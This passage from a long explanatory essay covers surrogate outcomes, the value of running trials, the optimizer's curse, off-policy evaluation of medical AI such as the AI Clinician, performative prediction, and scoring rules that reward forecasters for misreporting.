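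In a California training experiment with a long follow-up, a year and a half of data would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, using an index that predicts long-term outcomes from short-term ones. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with discounts for newspaper subscribers. After the first month, the index gave about the same estimates of the discounts' effects as actual revenue over 18 months did.

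*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the method. The groups in the short experiment must be comparable, which randomization ensures. Randomization doesn't guarantee the other two assumptions. The short-term outcomes must capture all of the treatment's later effect, so that among people with the same early employment, having taken the course makes no further difference to later employment. Early employment must also predict later employment in the experiment as it did in the older records.

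*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that the method can fail even if the whole effect passes through the short-term outcomes. For example, people with plenty of free time click more on a website and stay with it longer. Clicks therefore predict how long people stay, but a change that gets busy people to click more may not make them stay longer and may even drive them away.

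Technology companies have a lot of experience using short experiments to predict long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom said that long-term effects seldom have the opposite sign from short-term ones. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months isn't very long, and companies usually stop experiments that start badly, so they know less about whether bad early results would have lasted.

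Reversals do happen, especially when a change affects quality. Facebook once stopped using some of its quality signals, including those against clickbait, to rank content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A team can also spoil a good surrogate by aiming for it. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could send everyone a notification on day 7, which would raise activity that day but might not affect activity on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a surrogate learned from one class of experiment can mislead in another, and that a company must run at least some long experiments to validate one.

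### The drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

In medicine, relying on a surrogate has killed people. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors commonly gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats were suppressed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The trial assigned 755 patients to one of these drugs and 743 to placebo, and was stopped early, after patients had been followed for an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm.

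Extra heartbeats were a good predictor of death, and the drugs reduced them as intended. A surrogate index built from records of untreated patients would therefore have predicted fewer deaths. It would have been wrong because extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs didn't repair, and because the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms, a risk that records of untreated patients contain no information about. Pelacarsen was a milder failure of the same kind, since it lowered a blood particle but didn't prevent heart attacks.

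### AI predictions as surrogates

Researchers have begun to use AI predictions in the same way. For example, a model might estimate a person's risk of developing heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) studies a design that applies such a model to ECGs from before and after treatment. If the ECGs are taken two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second, so both predictions are for the same date. The difference between the predictions is the estimated effect of the treatment.

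This needs six assumptions, and the most important is again that the measurement captures everything the treatment does to the outcome. The data can't confirm this if nobody has yet seen the treated patients' outcomes. The model's accuracy can't confirm it either, as one of Dean and colleagues' simulations shows. Two hidden factors drive the outcome, and the treatment changes only the first:

| What the model's input measures well | Variation in outcomes explained | Error in the estimated effect |
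|---|---|---|
| The factor the treatment changes | 51% | −0.01 |
| The other factor | 51% | −0.53 |

The true effect is about 0.66. One model gets it nearly right and the other misses four-fifths of it, even though they look equally good on untreated patients.

Dean and colleagues recommend correcting the predictions with some real outcomes, as in prediction-powered inference. In the simulation, outcomes for 5% of the treated patients were enough to remove nearly all of the second model's error. The confidence interval was also about 30% narrower than one based on those outcomes alone. The correction reduces the number of measurements needed, but researchers still have to wait for the outcomes.

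They also tried the method on two breast cancer treatments that can damage the heart, anthracyclines and trastuzumab. The uncorrected predictions did better for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab. After they corrected the predictions using half the patients' outcomes, the results for both drugs were consistent with a conventional analysis of hospital records. That analysis wasn't randomized, so the agreement is only moderate evidence that either is right.

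An AI surrogate is much safer when it automates a measurement that doctors already trust. American regulators have accepted an AI system that helps to score liver biopsies in trials. Its output has to match pathologists' readings of the slides, which anyone can check now, rather than predict who will be ill in ten years. The biopsy score itself may still be a poor guide to patients' health, but that is also true in trials without AI.

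### A new version of the same system

AI systems raise a further problem because developers often replace them before a trial has finished. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) ask what a trial of one model shows about its successor.

Imagine that 1,000 patients took part in a trial in which doctors used an AI system for diagnosis, and 866 recovered. The developer then runs a new version on the same patients' data. The new version makes the same diagnosis as the old one in 900 cases, and we can assume for now that those patients would have had the same outcomes.

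| | Patients | Recovered with the old version | Possible recoveries with the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Only the new version is right | 80 | 40 | 40 to 80 |
| Only the old version is right | 20 | 16 | 0 to 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 866 | 850 to 906 |

Without the last column's limits on the 100 disputed cases, the total could be anywhere from 810 to 910. The narrower range depends on the assumption that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual correctness. That range still includes 866, so although the new version is right more often, the trial can't show that more patients would recover with it.

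The full method also allows for the possibility that doctors will follow a system more readily once they know it is accurate, which helps patients when the system is right and harms them when it is wrong. In that case, the 900 cases set a limit in only one direction, and the range can get wider.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated bail decisions based on real defendants' characteristics. A system warned judges about people who might not appear in court. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1 that rewarded appearances and penalized unnecessary bail. Across five experiments, their ranges for the score were 0.12 to 0.45 wide, compared with 0.28 to 0.80 for an earlier method, and all contained the true value. The ranges were widest when the new system raised far more alerts than anyone had tried before. But the five true values all lay between 0.695 and 0.728, so even the narrowest range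 was several times too wide to show differences that small.

The assumption of counterfactual correctness can also fail. A system may correctly detect a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused trouble, and the patient may then be harmed by surgery she didn't need. If a trial has included two versions of the system that disagree, researchers can check whether patients did worse with the correct version in cases where only one was right. Worse outcomes would refute the assumption, but finding none wouldn't prove that it holds for the next version.

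The method works best when researchers eventually learn the correct answer for every patient, as they often do with a diagnosis. It is much harder to apply to a system that recommends treatments, because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the treatments she didn't get.

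## When is an experiment worth its cost and delay?

Even if a model has made a trial smaller, the trial still takes time, and patients go without the treatment until the results are in. If the treatment works, some of them will die whom it would have saved. Whether to wait depends on how likely the trial is to change the decision, how much a better decision is worth, and how much harm the delay does. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision, which is zero if the trial couldn't change the decision.

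### A drug for a million patients

Suppose a drug could reach a million patients over several years. A model predicts that it works, and a health service thinks the model is right with probability p. Per thousand patients, the drug saves 10 lives if the model is right and causes 20 extra deaths if it is wrong. A perfect trial would settle the question, but the first 200,000 patients would go untreated while it ran.

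If the service adopts the drug now, it can expect to save

10,000p − 20,000(1 − p) = 30,000p − 20,000 lives.

If adoption waits for the experiment, the other 800,000 patients get the drug only if it works, which saves 8,000p lives on average, where p is the probability that it works. Adopting now is better only if 22,000p is more than 20,000, which means p must be above about 0.91.

If no trial were possible, the service should adopt the drug whenever p is above two-thirds. When p is between two-thirds and 0.91, adopting the drug now saves lives on average, but running the trial first saves more. At p = 0.8, adopting now saves an average of 4,000 lives and waiting for the trial saves 6,400. A model whose predictions of success come true 80% of the time would therefore not be reliable enough to replace this trial.

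The threshold depends on the stakes. If the drug saves b lives per thousand when it works and costs h when it doesn't, and a share d of the patients would go untreated during the trial, adopting now is better when

p > h / (h + d × b).

A trial that delayed treatment for only 20,000 patients would raise the threshold to 0.99. If a bad drug caused 1 death per thousand instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 0.33, and it could be right to adopt the drug even if the model was probably wrong. Regulators' ratings of model risk account for h, but they mostly leave out the harm done by waiting.

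### Would anyone notice the harm?

The calculation so far assumes that the service would give a harmful drug to all million patients. Suppose instead that it would notice the harm and withdraw the drug after 200,000 patients. A wrong decision would then cause 4,000 deaths instead of 20,000, and adopting the drug now would be better if 10,000p − 4,000(1 − p) > 8,000p, or p is above about 0.67.

Doctors might not notice the harm. If 10% of these patients die without the drug and 12% die with it, a doctor who treats 50 of them would expect six deaths instead of five, which nobody would find suspicious. National statistics would show the rise, but a bad winter or sicker patients could also explain it. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones brings back the problem of confounding.

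Four Oxford trial researchers argue in *The Magic of Randomization versus the Myth of Real-World Evidence* (Collins, Bowman and colleagues, 2020) that observational studies can't generally be trusted to detect effects smaller than a doubling or halving of risk. They cite a study of the whole Danish population in which people taking cholesterol-lowering statins were 15% less likely to die of cancer. Randomized trials with more than 10,000 cases of cancer found no such effect. The Danish statin users were also about a quarter more likely to die of cardiovascular disease, presumably because doctors had prescribed statins to people at higher risk. Trials show that statins prevent these deaths, but statistical adjustment of the Danish data shrank the difference without revealing the benefit.

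Someone watching those records for signs of harm might have withdrawn a drug that saves lives. In the example, suppose a good drug has a one-in-four chance of looking harmful and being withdrawn after 200,000 patients. It would save 2,000 lives if withdrawn and 10,000 otherwise, an average of 8,000. A good drug also saves 8,000 lives if the service waits for the trial, and waiting avoids the risk of giving people a bad one, so adopting first would never be better under this withdrawal rule.

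Records are more useful for rare and striking harms. Collins and colleagues give the example of Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness that researchers linked to aspirin without a trial.

The service could also give the drug to a random half of the first 200,000 patients. This would provide a comparison group without making everyone wait:

| Policy | Expected lives saved if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Adopt now and never withdraw | 4,000 |
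| Treat nobody until the trial reports | 6,400 |
| Treat a random half until the trial reports | 6,800 |
| Adopt now and always notice harm | 7,200 |

### The case against trials as the default

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that people trust such trials too much. They say that the best method depends on the question and on what people already know, and that before running a trial, researchers should check that its answer will be useful enough to justify its cost.

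Their first complaint is that the result of a single trial, especially a small one, can be far from the truth by chance. If the drug in the example lowers the death rate from 10% to 9%, a trial with 500 patients in each group has about a 30% chance of making the drug look harmful. With 20,000 in each group, the chance is well under 1%.

Outliers make small trials less reliable. A few borrowers may build thriving businesses with a small loan while most gain nothing, so the result depends heavily on which group those few end up in. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of a treatment like this whose average effect in the wider population was zero. The usual test should have found a false effect 5% of the time, but it did so 14% of the time with 25 people in each group, and 6% with 500.

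A trial measures the effect on the people who took part, who are seldom typical. Vivalt collected 29 estimates of how much school attendance changes when governments pay families to send their children. The estimates ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Expanding a programme can also change its effect. Fertilizer may raise the incomes of the few farmers who get it in a trial, but if every farmer gets it, the larger harvest may lower crop prices so much that they all earn less.

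Frieden (2017), a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reaches a similar conclusion about public health. In *Evidence for Health Decision Making*, he argues that many other kinds of data can justify action.

The statistician Stephen Senn accepts much of what Deaton and Cartwright say about applying trial results elsewhere, but not their criticism of the results themselves. In *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain* (2018), he replies that trials don't need perfectly balanced groups, because the standard error already allows for chance imbalances. When he ran a simulation similar to theirs, the test found false effects only about 4% of the time. He suspects the results differed because he tested whether the treatment did anything to the people in the trial, whereas Deaton and Cartwright asked about its average effect in a wider population.

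A health service deciding about a million patients does care about the wider population, so their warning is relevant to it. But the warning isn't a reason to prefer other methods, because, as the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in response to both sides, the same criticisms apply to studies without randomization. An analyst with records of 50 borrowers would have the same trouble with outliers and would also have to deal with confounding. Imbens (2018) worries in *Comments On* that the critique could draw economists away from the methods that have made their work more credible since the 1980s.

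The argument about who takes part is stronger, because it affects what a trial is worth. A doctor may learn little about a frail woman of 85 from a trial in healthy young men. Collins and colleagues respond that a drug's proportional effect is usually similar in different groups, unless there is good reason to expect otherwise. So if a drug cuts heart attacks by a fifth in a trial, a doctor can apply that fraction to her own patients' risk. Deaton and Cartwright, in a later reply to critics, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), doubt that this always works in medicine and are sure it doesn't in economics.

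Collins and colleagues also argue that much of the cost and delay is unnecessary. They blame rules that have made trials more complicated without making them more reliable, and recommend using electronic records to recruit patients and follow them up. A few weeks after their article was published, one of them, Martin Landray, helped to start RECOVERY, a British trial that applied these principles to testing COVID-19 treatments. Within about three months, it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. When a trial can be that quick, a prediction has to be very reliable to justify acting on it without running the trial.

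### Effects that need no trial

Some treatments work so well that a trial would add nothing. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The child's mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose within seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it stayed in place for 720 ten-second periods and moved in the next one. If we count half a success in the first two hours to avoid dividing by zero, the success rate rose by a factor of 1 / (0.5/720) = 1,440.

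"When are randomised trials unnecessary? Picking signal from noise" proposes a rule of thumb that an effect is probably real if it changes the rate of an outcome by a factor of more than 10 and would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Hidden differences between patients are seldom large enough to produce such a ratio. The rule works best for stable conditions, since a bead stuck in a child's nose rarely moves by itself but migraines come and go. Hormone therapy would have failed the test because its apparent benefit was only about a factor of two. The drug in the example falls even further short, since it changes the death rate by a factor of 1.1.

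Doctors often think they have a treatment of this kind when they don't. In 2003 two researchers joked in the *BMJ* that no randomized trial had ever shown that parachutes work. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues, 2018) found 35 papers that cited the joke to argue that some medical practice didn't need a trial. Researchers had started or finished trials for 22 of the 35 claims. Six of those claims held up, five failed, five had mixed results, and the other six had no results yet or never would have any. One of the failures was putting stents in narrowed kidney arteries, which two of the papers had compared to a parachute.

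*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) describes a trial in which 23 people jumped from parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average jump was 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or was badly hurt. The people who declined to take part were flying at about 9,000 metres when they were asked. The trial is satire, but the problem it illustrates is real. If people already believe that a treatment works, those who need it most may refuse to join a trial in which they might not get it. The trial will then measure the treatment's effect on people who had little to gain.

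### When nobody may run the experiment

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon by exploding it in September 1992. Since then, its laboratories have had to judge from simulations, inspections and smaller experiments whether the weapons would still work. Every year the three laboratory directors send the Secretary of Energy their assessments and say whether they think explosive testing needs to resume.

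In *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, Goodwin and Juzaitis describe quantification of margins and uncertainties, a method agreed on by the two laboratories responsible for designing the explosives. Physicists divide the explosion into stages and identify conditions that the weapon must meet at each one. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, calls these conditions "gates". For example, the first explosion inside a modern warhead has to be powerful enough to set off the second. The margin (M) is the gap between the expected performance and the minimum needed, and the uncertainty (U) is how far off the estimates could be. The weapon should work if M is comfortably larger than U at every gate.

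The real figures are secret, but suppose the first explosion needs a yield of at least 5 units, and the simulation predicts 8, give or take 1.5. The margin is 3, twice the uncertainty. If ageing lowers the prediction to 6.5 and raises the uncertainty to 2, the margin falls to 1.5, which is less than the uncertainty, so the laboratory can no longer be confident that the yield will be high enough. It could replace the aged parts to restore the margin, or study them to reduce the uncertainty.

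The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009) called the methodology "sound and valuable". The hard part is estimating the uncertainty. A senior manager at Sandia, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, described quantifying it at the time as a goal rather than a reality.

The estimate is credible largely because the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by 1992. Physicists can simulate an old test and compare the result with what happened. This is a good guide to the simulation's errors for weapons like those tested, but a much weaker one for a new kind of weapon. So when the laboratories planned a replacement warhead in the 2000s, they started from tested designs and increased the yield of the first explosion to add margin for error.

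Most medical predictions lack both the record and the gates. Pelacarsen's developers couldn't calculate a margin, because nobody knew whether lowering lipoprotein(a) would prevent heart attacks, or how low it would have to go.

An experiment can be a bad idea even for a country that would learn from it, if it leads rivals to run their own and they learn more. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found it unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. China has carried out only 45 tests, so it would probably learn more from each new one than the United States would.

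### Trials that a model expects to fail

In medicine, the usual objection to an experiment is that it may harm the people in it. *Evidence-based uncertainty* states the common view that randomizing patients is ethical only under equipoise, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Otherwise, doctors would knowingly give some patients the worse treatment.

Deaton and Cartwright argue that researchers broke this rule with ECMO, a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. In early use, it seemed to cut the death rate from 80% to 20%. The inventors then ran a trial that made each baby more likely to get whichever treatment had been working. One baby got ordinary care and died, while eleven got ECMO and lived. Other doctors wanted a more conventional trial. In that trial, four of the ten babies given ordinary care died, and none of the nine given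 ECMO died.

Those four deaths are hard to defend to the parents. But the trial showed that the earlier figures were a poor guide. If 80% of babies still died with ordinary care, the chance of four or fewer deaths among ten would be less than 1%. A British trial of 185 babies, published in 1996, confirmed that ECMO saves lives, but 32% died with it and 59% without it, a much smaller difference than the inventors had reported.

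An AI forecast could create the same conflict before a trial starts. Suppose a model predicts that the drug in the earlier example has only a 20% chance of working, and a trial would give it to 10,000 people. The drug would save 100 of them if it works and kill 200 if it doesn't, so the trial would cause an average of 140 additional deaths among those who get the drug. But it would save an average of 1,600 later patients, because there is a 20% chance of finding a drug that saves 8,000. Someone who counts only lives would therefore run the trial, while someone who thinks doctors owe their own patients the best available care would refuse.

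The rule of equipoise doesn't settle this, because ethicists disagree about whose uncertainty counts. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes a long debate over whether each doctor has to be uncertain or whether uncertainty among doctors as a group is enough. On the second view, one company's forecast doesn't rule out a trial while informed experts still disagree with it. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* adds that equipoise needn't mean that both treatments are equally likely to be better. But if a model had been right about hundreds of trials, experts would have little reason to keep disagreeing with it, and both views would then give the same answer.

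The case for a trial also depends on whether the model predicts harm or only a lack of benefit. Many drugs fail because they do nothing, and volunteers who take one in addition to their usual care face little more than lost time and some side effects. A forecast that a drug will kill people is a much stronger reason not to give it to them. Forecasters should therefore give separate probabilities for harm and for lack of benefit. A company that runs the trial anyway should show volunteers the forecast and the forecaster's record so that they can decide whether to take part. Some patients with no other options would still accept a 20% chance.

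## What changes when the prediction decides what is done?

A model can predict experiments well when people chose those experiments without using it. That record is a weaker guide to the model's accuracy once someone uses it to decide what to do. The user will tend to pick options whose results the model overestimates, people may change their behaviour in response, and nobody sees what the rejected options would have done.

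### The best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a ministry is choosing among 100 programmes whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A model predicts each effect with an independent error that has the same mean and standard deviation. The ministry picks the programme with the highest prediction. On average, that prediction is about 3.5, but the programme's true effect is only about 1.8.

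A programme can come top because it is good or because the model's error happened to favour it, and the winner usually has some of both. The gap grows with the number of options:

| Options | Prediction for the winner | What the winner delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The effect is weaker when the options differ a lot, because estimation errors then seldom change which option ranks first. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation of estimation error apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 paper reported 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.

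Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the choice may still be good even though the estimate is wrong. The ministry's programme delivered 1.8, which is a good result given that one picked at random would deliver zero on average and the best of the 100 would deliver about 2.5. But if a programme has to deliver 2.5 to justify its cost, the error in the estimate will lead the ministry to approve one that isn't worth it.

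The same thing can happen with a single option if people adopt it only when it looks good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better on a test. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 point and the test has a standard error of 1 point. The change will appear to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases the average measured gain will be about half a point.

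### Correcting for luck

The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each prediction towards the average:

corrected prediction = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (prediction − m).

Here m is the average true effect, and τ and s are the standard deviations of the true effects and of the errors. For the ministry the fraction is one half, so 3.5 becomes about 1.8. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the prompts given to language models, estimated an average effect of 1.02% across its variants, with a τ of 1.88% and a typical s of 3.05%. The fraction is then about 0.28, so a variant that seemed to give a 6% improvement would probably give about 2.4%.

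Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. If the prediction is 3 for one programme, with an s of 1.5, and 2 for another, with an s of 0.5, the corrected figures are 0.9 and 1.6.

However, the ministry has to know how large the model's errors are. If it believes s is 0.5 when it is really 1, it will correct 3.5 only to 2.8. Shrinking towards the average prediction also can't remove an error that all the predictions share. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several ways to correct the estimated effect of an experiment's winner and found that none was best in every setting. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed greatly, but when they were similar it was better to pick the winner using one part of the data and estimate its effect from another. The ministry could likewise get an unbiased estimate by running a new experiment on the winning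 programme, without testing the other 99.

### Placing refugees

Predictions of what a new policy would achieve often have this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers in one leading journal that used a model to choose decisions and reported how much better those decisions would be. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

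Bastani and colleagues then simulated an algorithm that assigns refugees to the cities where it predicts they are most likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. By the usual method, the algorithm still appeared to raise employment by about 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

An accurate model doesn't prevent this. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises in proportion to the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to patients on random doses accounts for 96% of the variation in benefit, but it predicts that the maximum dose is best, so a doctor who relies on it will give every patient a dose that does nothing. Fitting a second line to a separate group of patients won't reveal the error, because that line will be wrong in the same place.

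Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who first proposed the refugee algorithm, replied in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They used the results of refugees in the United States whom officials had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. The original model had predicted a gain of 13 percentage points in employment. Three other methods gave estimates of 10, 11 and 14 points for the same assignments. This suggests that the gain was real, but two of the three confidence intervals included zero.

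*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 2,000 cases placed in Switzerland between 2020 and 2023, each a family or a single person. Three years later, employment was 4.6 percentage points higher among the refugees for whom the algorithm had recommended a canton (confidence interval 0.8 to 8.5). An earlier test on Swiss records had predicted a gain of 11 points.

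Factors other than the optimizer's curse may explain part of the shortfall. The trial had to spread each nationality across the cantons, a requirement the earlier test did not have, and it began just before the pandemic changed the job market. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the algorithm was predicted to raise the share of months worked by 3.0 percentage points, and it raised the share by 3.9. The algorithm was worth using, even though it delivered less than half of what its developers first predicted.

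### When people respond to the prediction

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a new policy can change the relationships used to predict its effects, so past data can be a misleading guide to what the policy will do. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment has usually been lower in years of high inflation, and a government raises inflation to create jobs. The pattern arose while workers and firms expected prices to rise slowly. Once they notice the new policy, they will expect higher prices and build them into wages, and the extra jobs may disappear.

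Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of such feedback in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. In their account, the distribution is D(θ), which depends on the model θ in use.

Suppose a bank charges borrowers more interest when its model predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest causes some defaults. Say the default rate is 5% plus half of the predicted rate. If the model predicts 5%, then 7.5% of borrowers will default. If the bank retrains it to predict 7.5%, the default rate rises to 8.75%, and with further retraining it approaches 10%. At 10% the prediction is right, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and they proved that retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions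 and the measure of error is well behaved. But the stable model is accurate only under the interest rates it helped set, and the extra interest causes half of the defaults.

In medicine, a prognosis can come true because doctors act on it. Kyra Becker and colleagues warned about this in 2001, after studying patients with bleeding in the brain. Doctors withdrew life support from patients they expected to do badly, which made those patients' deaths look inevitable in the data used to build prognostic models.

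A model might predict a 90% death rate for 100 patients in a coma when only 60 would die with continued care. If doctors then withdraw care from all of them, all 100 will die. The model will look slightly too optimistic, and retraining it on these records will raise its prediction to 100%. Conversely, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors save her by treating her sooner, its useful warning will look like a mistake in the records.

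To find out how the comatose patients would have fared, doctors have to continue care for at least some of them regardless of the prediction. Some researchers have looked for such patients in countries like Italy, where doctors seldom withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest.

Like the fertilizer that pays off only while few farmers use it, the Swiss algorithm might work less well if it placed every refugee, because people with similar skills could compete for the same jobs. A trial of 2,000 cases spread over three and a half years would hardly show this.

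### The patients who happened to follow the policy

A hospital may want to know how well a new policy would work before using it on anyone. Off-policy evaluation, as Taufiq (2024) defines it in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, estimates the performance of one policy from data collected under another. The usual method gives each past patient a weight:

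weight = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy makes that decision) / (probability that the doctors made it).

Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy count for more. If the policy always recommends one particular dose, a patient counts only if her doctors gave that dose every time. If doctors give that dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 will have received it at each of 13 decisions.

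The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, a system for recommending doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted the patient into one of 750 states in each block, and recommended doses. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But the developers had tested it only on past records, and no doctor had treated a patient on its advice.

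In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, showed how few patients such a test may rest on. They trained a similar policy and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients were treated as it recommended throughout, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always making the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports an effective sample of 3 patients out of 2,531 for its dosing policy.

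Such small samples can make terrible policies look good. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, the policy that seemed best was never to treat anyone. Only patients who got neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs counted towards its score, and they were less ill than the rest. In a related error, the learning algorithm tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the untried alternative looked better.

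Using the model's own predictions avoids the shortage of matching patients but brings back the optimizer's curse. The model's predicted score for its policy was higher than its score would have been for every patient surviving with a stay of the usual length.

The AI Clinician's developers had also found that patients were least likely to die when their doctors gave the doses it recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, but also for one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so the patients whose doses were far from the recommendation were mostly those on high doses, who were the sickest.

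In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician, partly because a policy of giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of their tests. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that Jeter's team had used a different model and a small part of the data. They also argued that the AI Clinician wasn't simply benefiting from the healthiest patients, because it recommended more blood-pressure drugs than doctors gave. They had restricted it to fairly common treatments, and in 513 of the 750 patient states, doctors had given the recommended treatment to more than 5% of patients.

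That restriction makes absurd advice less likely, but it doesn't solve the sample-size problem. If 5% of patients get the recommended treatment at each step, only one in 400 will get it twice in a row. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, and that the system needed prospective tests before doctors could use it.

Those tests have been slow to arrive. A registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study of the system running in real time in intensive care. The study was due to include 64 participants and finish in June 2023, but its status is unknown. It was also observational and too small to measure an effect on deaths. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still lists the absence of prospective randomized trials as a major barrier to using such systems.

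Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do. This is sensible, but it means past records are least useful for judging advice that differs most from current practice.

### An adviser who gains by misleading

So far the predictions have been honest. But suppose a charity pays an adviser according to the accuracy of her forecasts. It is choosing between project A, which she believes has a 60% chance of success, and project B, which she gives a 10% chance. The charity will run the project with the higher forecast and pay her

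1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a single event that will happen anyway, this rule rewards honesty, because she maximizes her expected payment by reporting what she believes.

Here, however, her forecasts determine which event the charity observes. If she is honest, it runs A and her expected score is 0.76. If she claims that A has only a 5% chance, it runs B, so nobody will find out that she lied about A. Her expected score is then 0.91, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success.

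In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that when the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest forecast, the standard scoring rules can reward a single expert for misreporting. They also constructed an unusual rule that works better for one expert. But the problem is harder to avoid in a decision market, where several people forecast what each action would achieve and the decision-maker acts on the combined forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the decision-maker in such a market always takes the action with the highest forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is always the best strategy.

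Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues then proved that a decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being taken. They also showed that, when this condition holds, the decision-maker can reward honesty by dividing each payment by the probability with which she chose the action she took.

Suppose the charity runs the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

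| How the charity chooses and pays | Expected payment if honest | If she claims A has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs the favourite | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Runs the other project 10% of the time, with ordinary payments | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| The same, but divides each payment by the project's probability | 1.67 | 1.37 |

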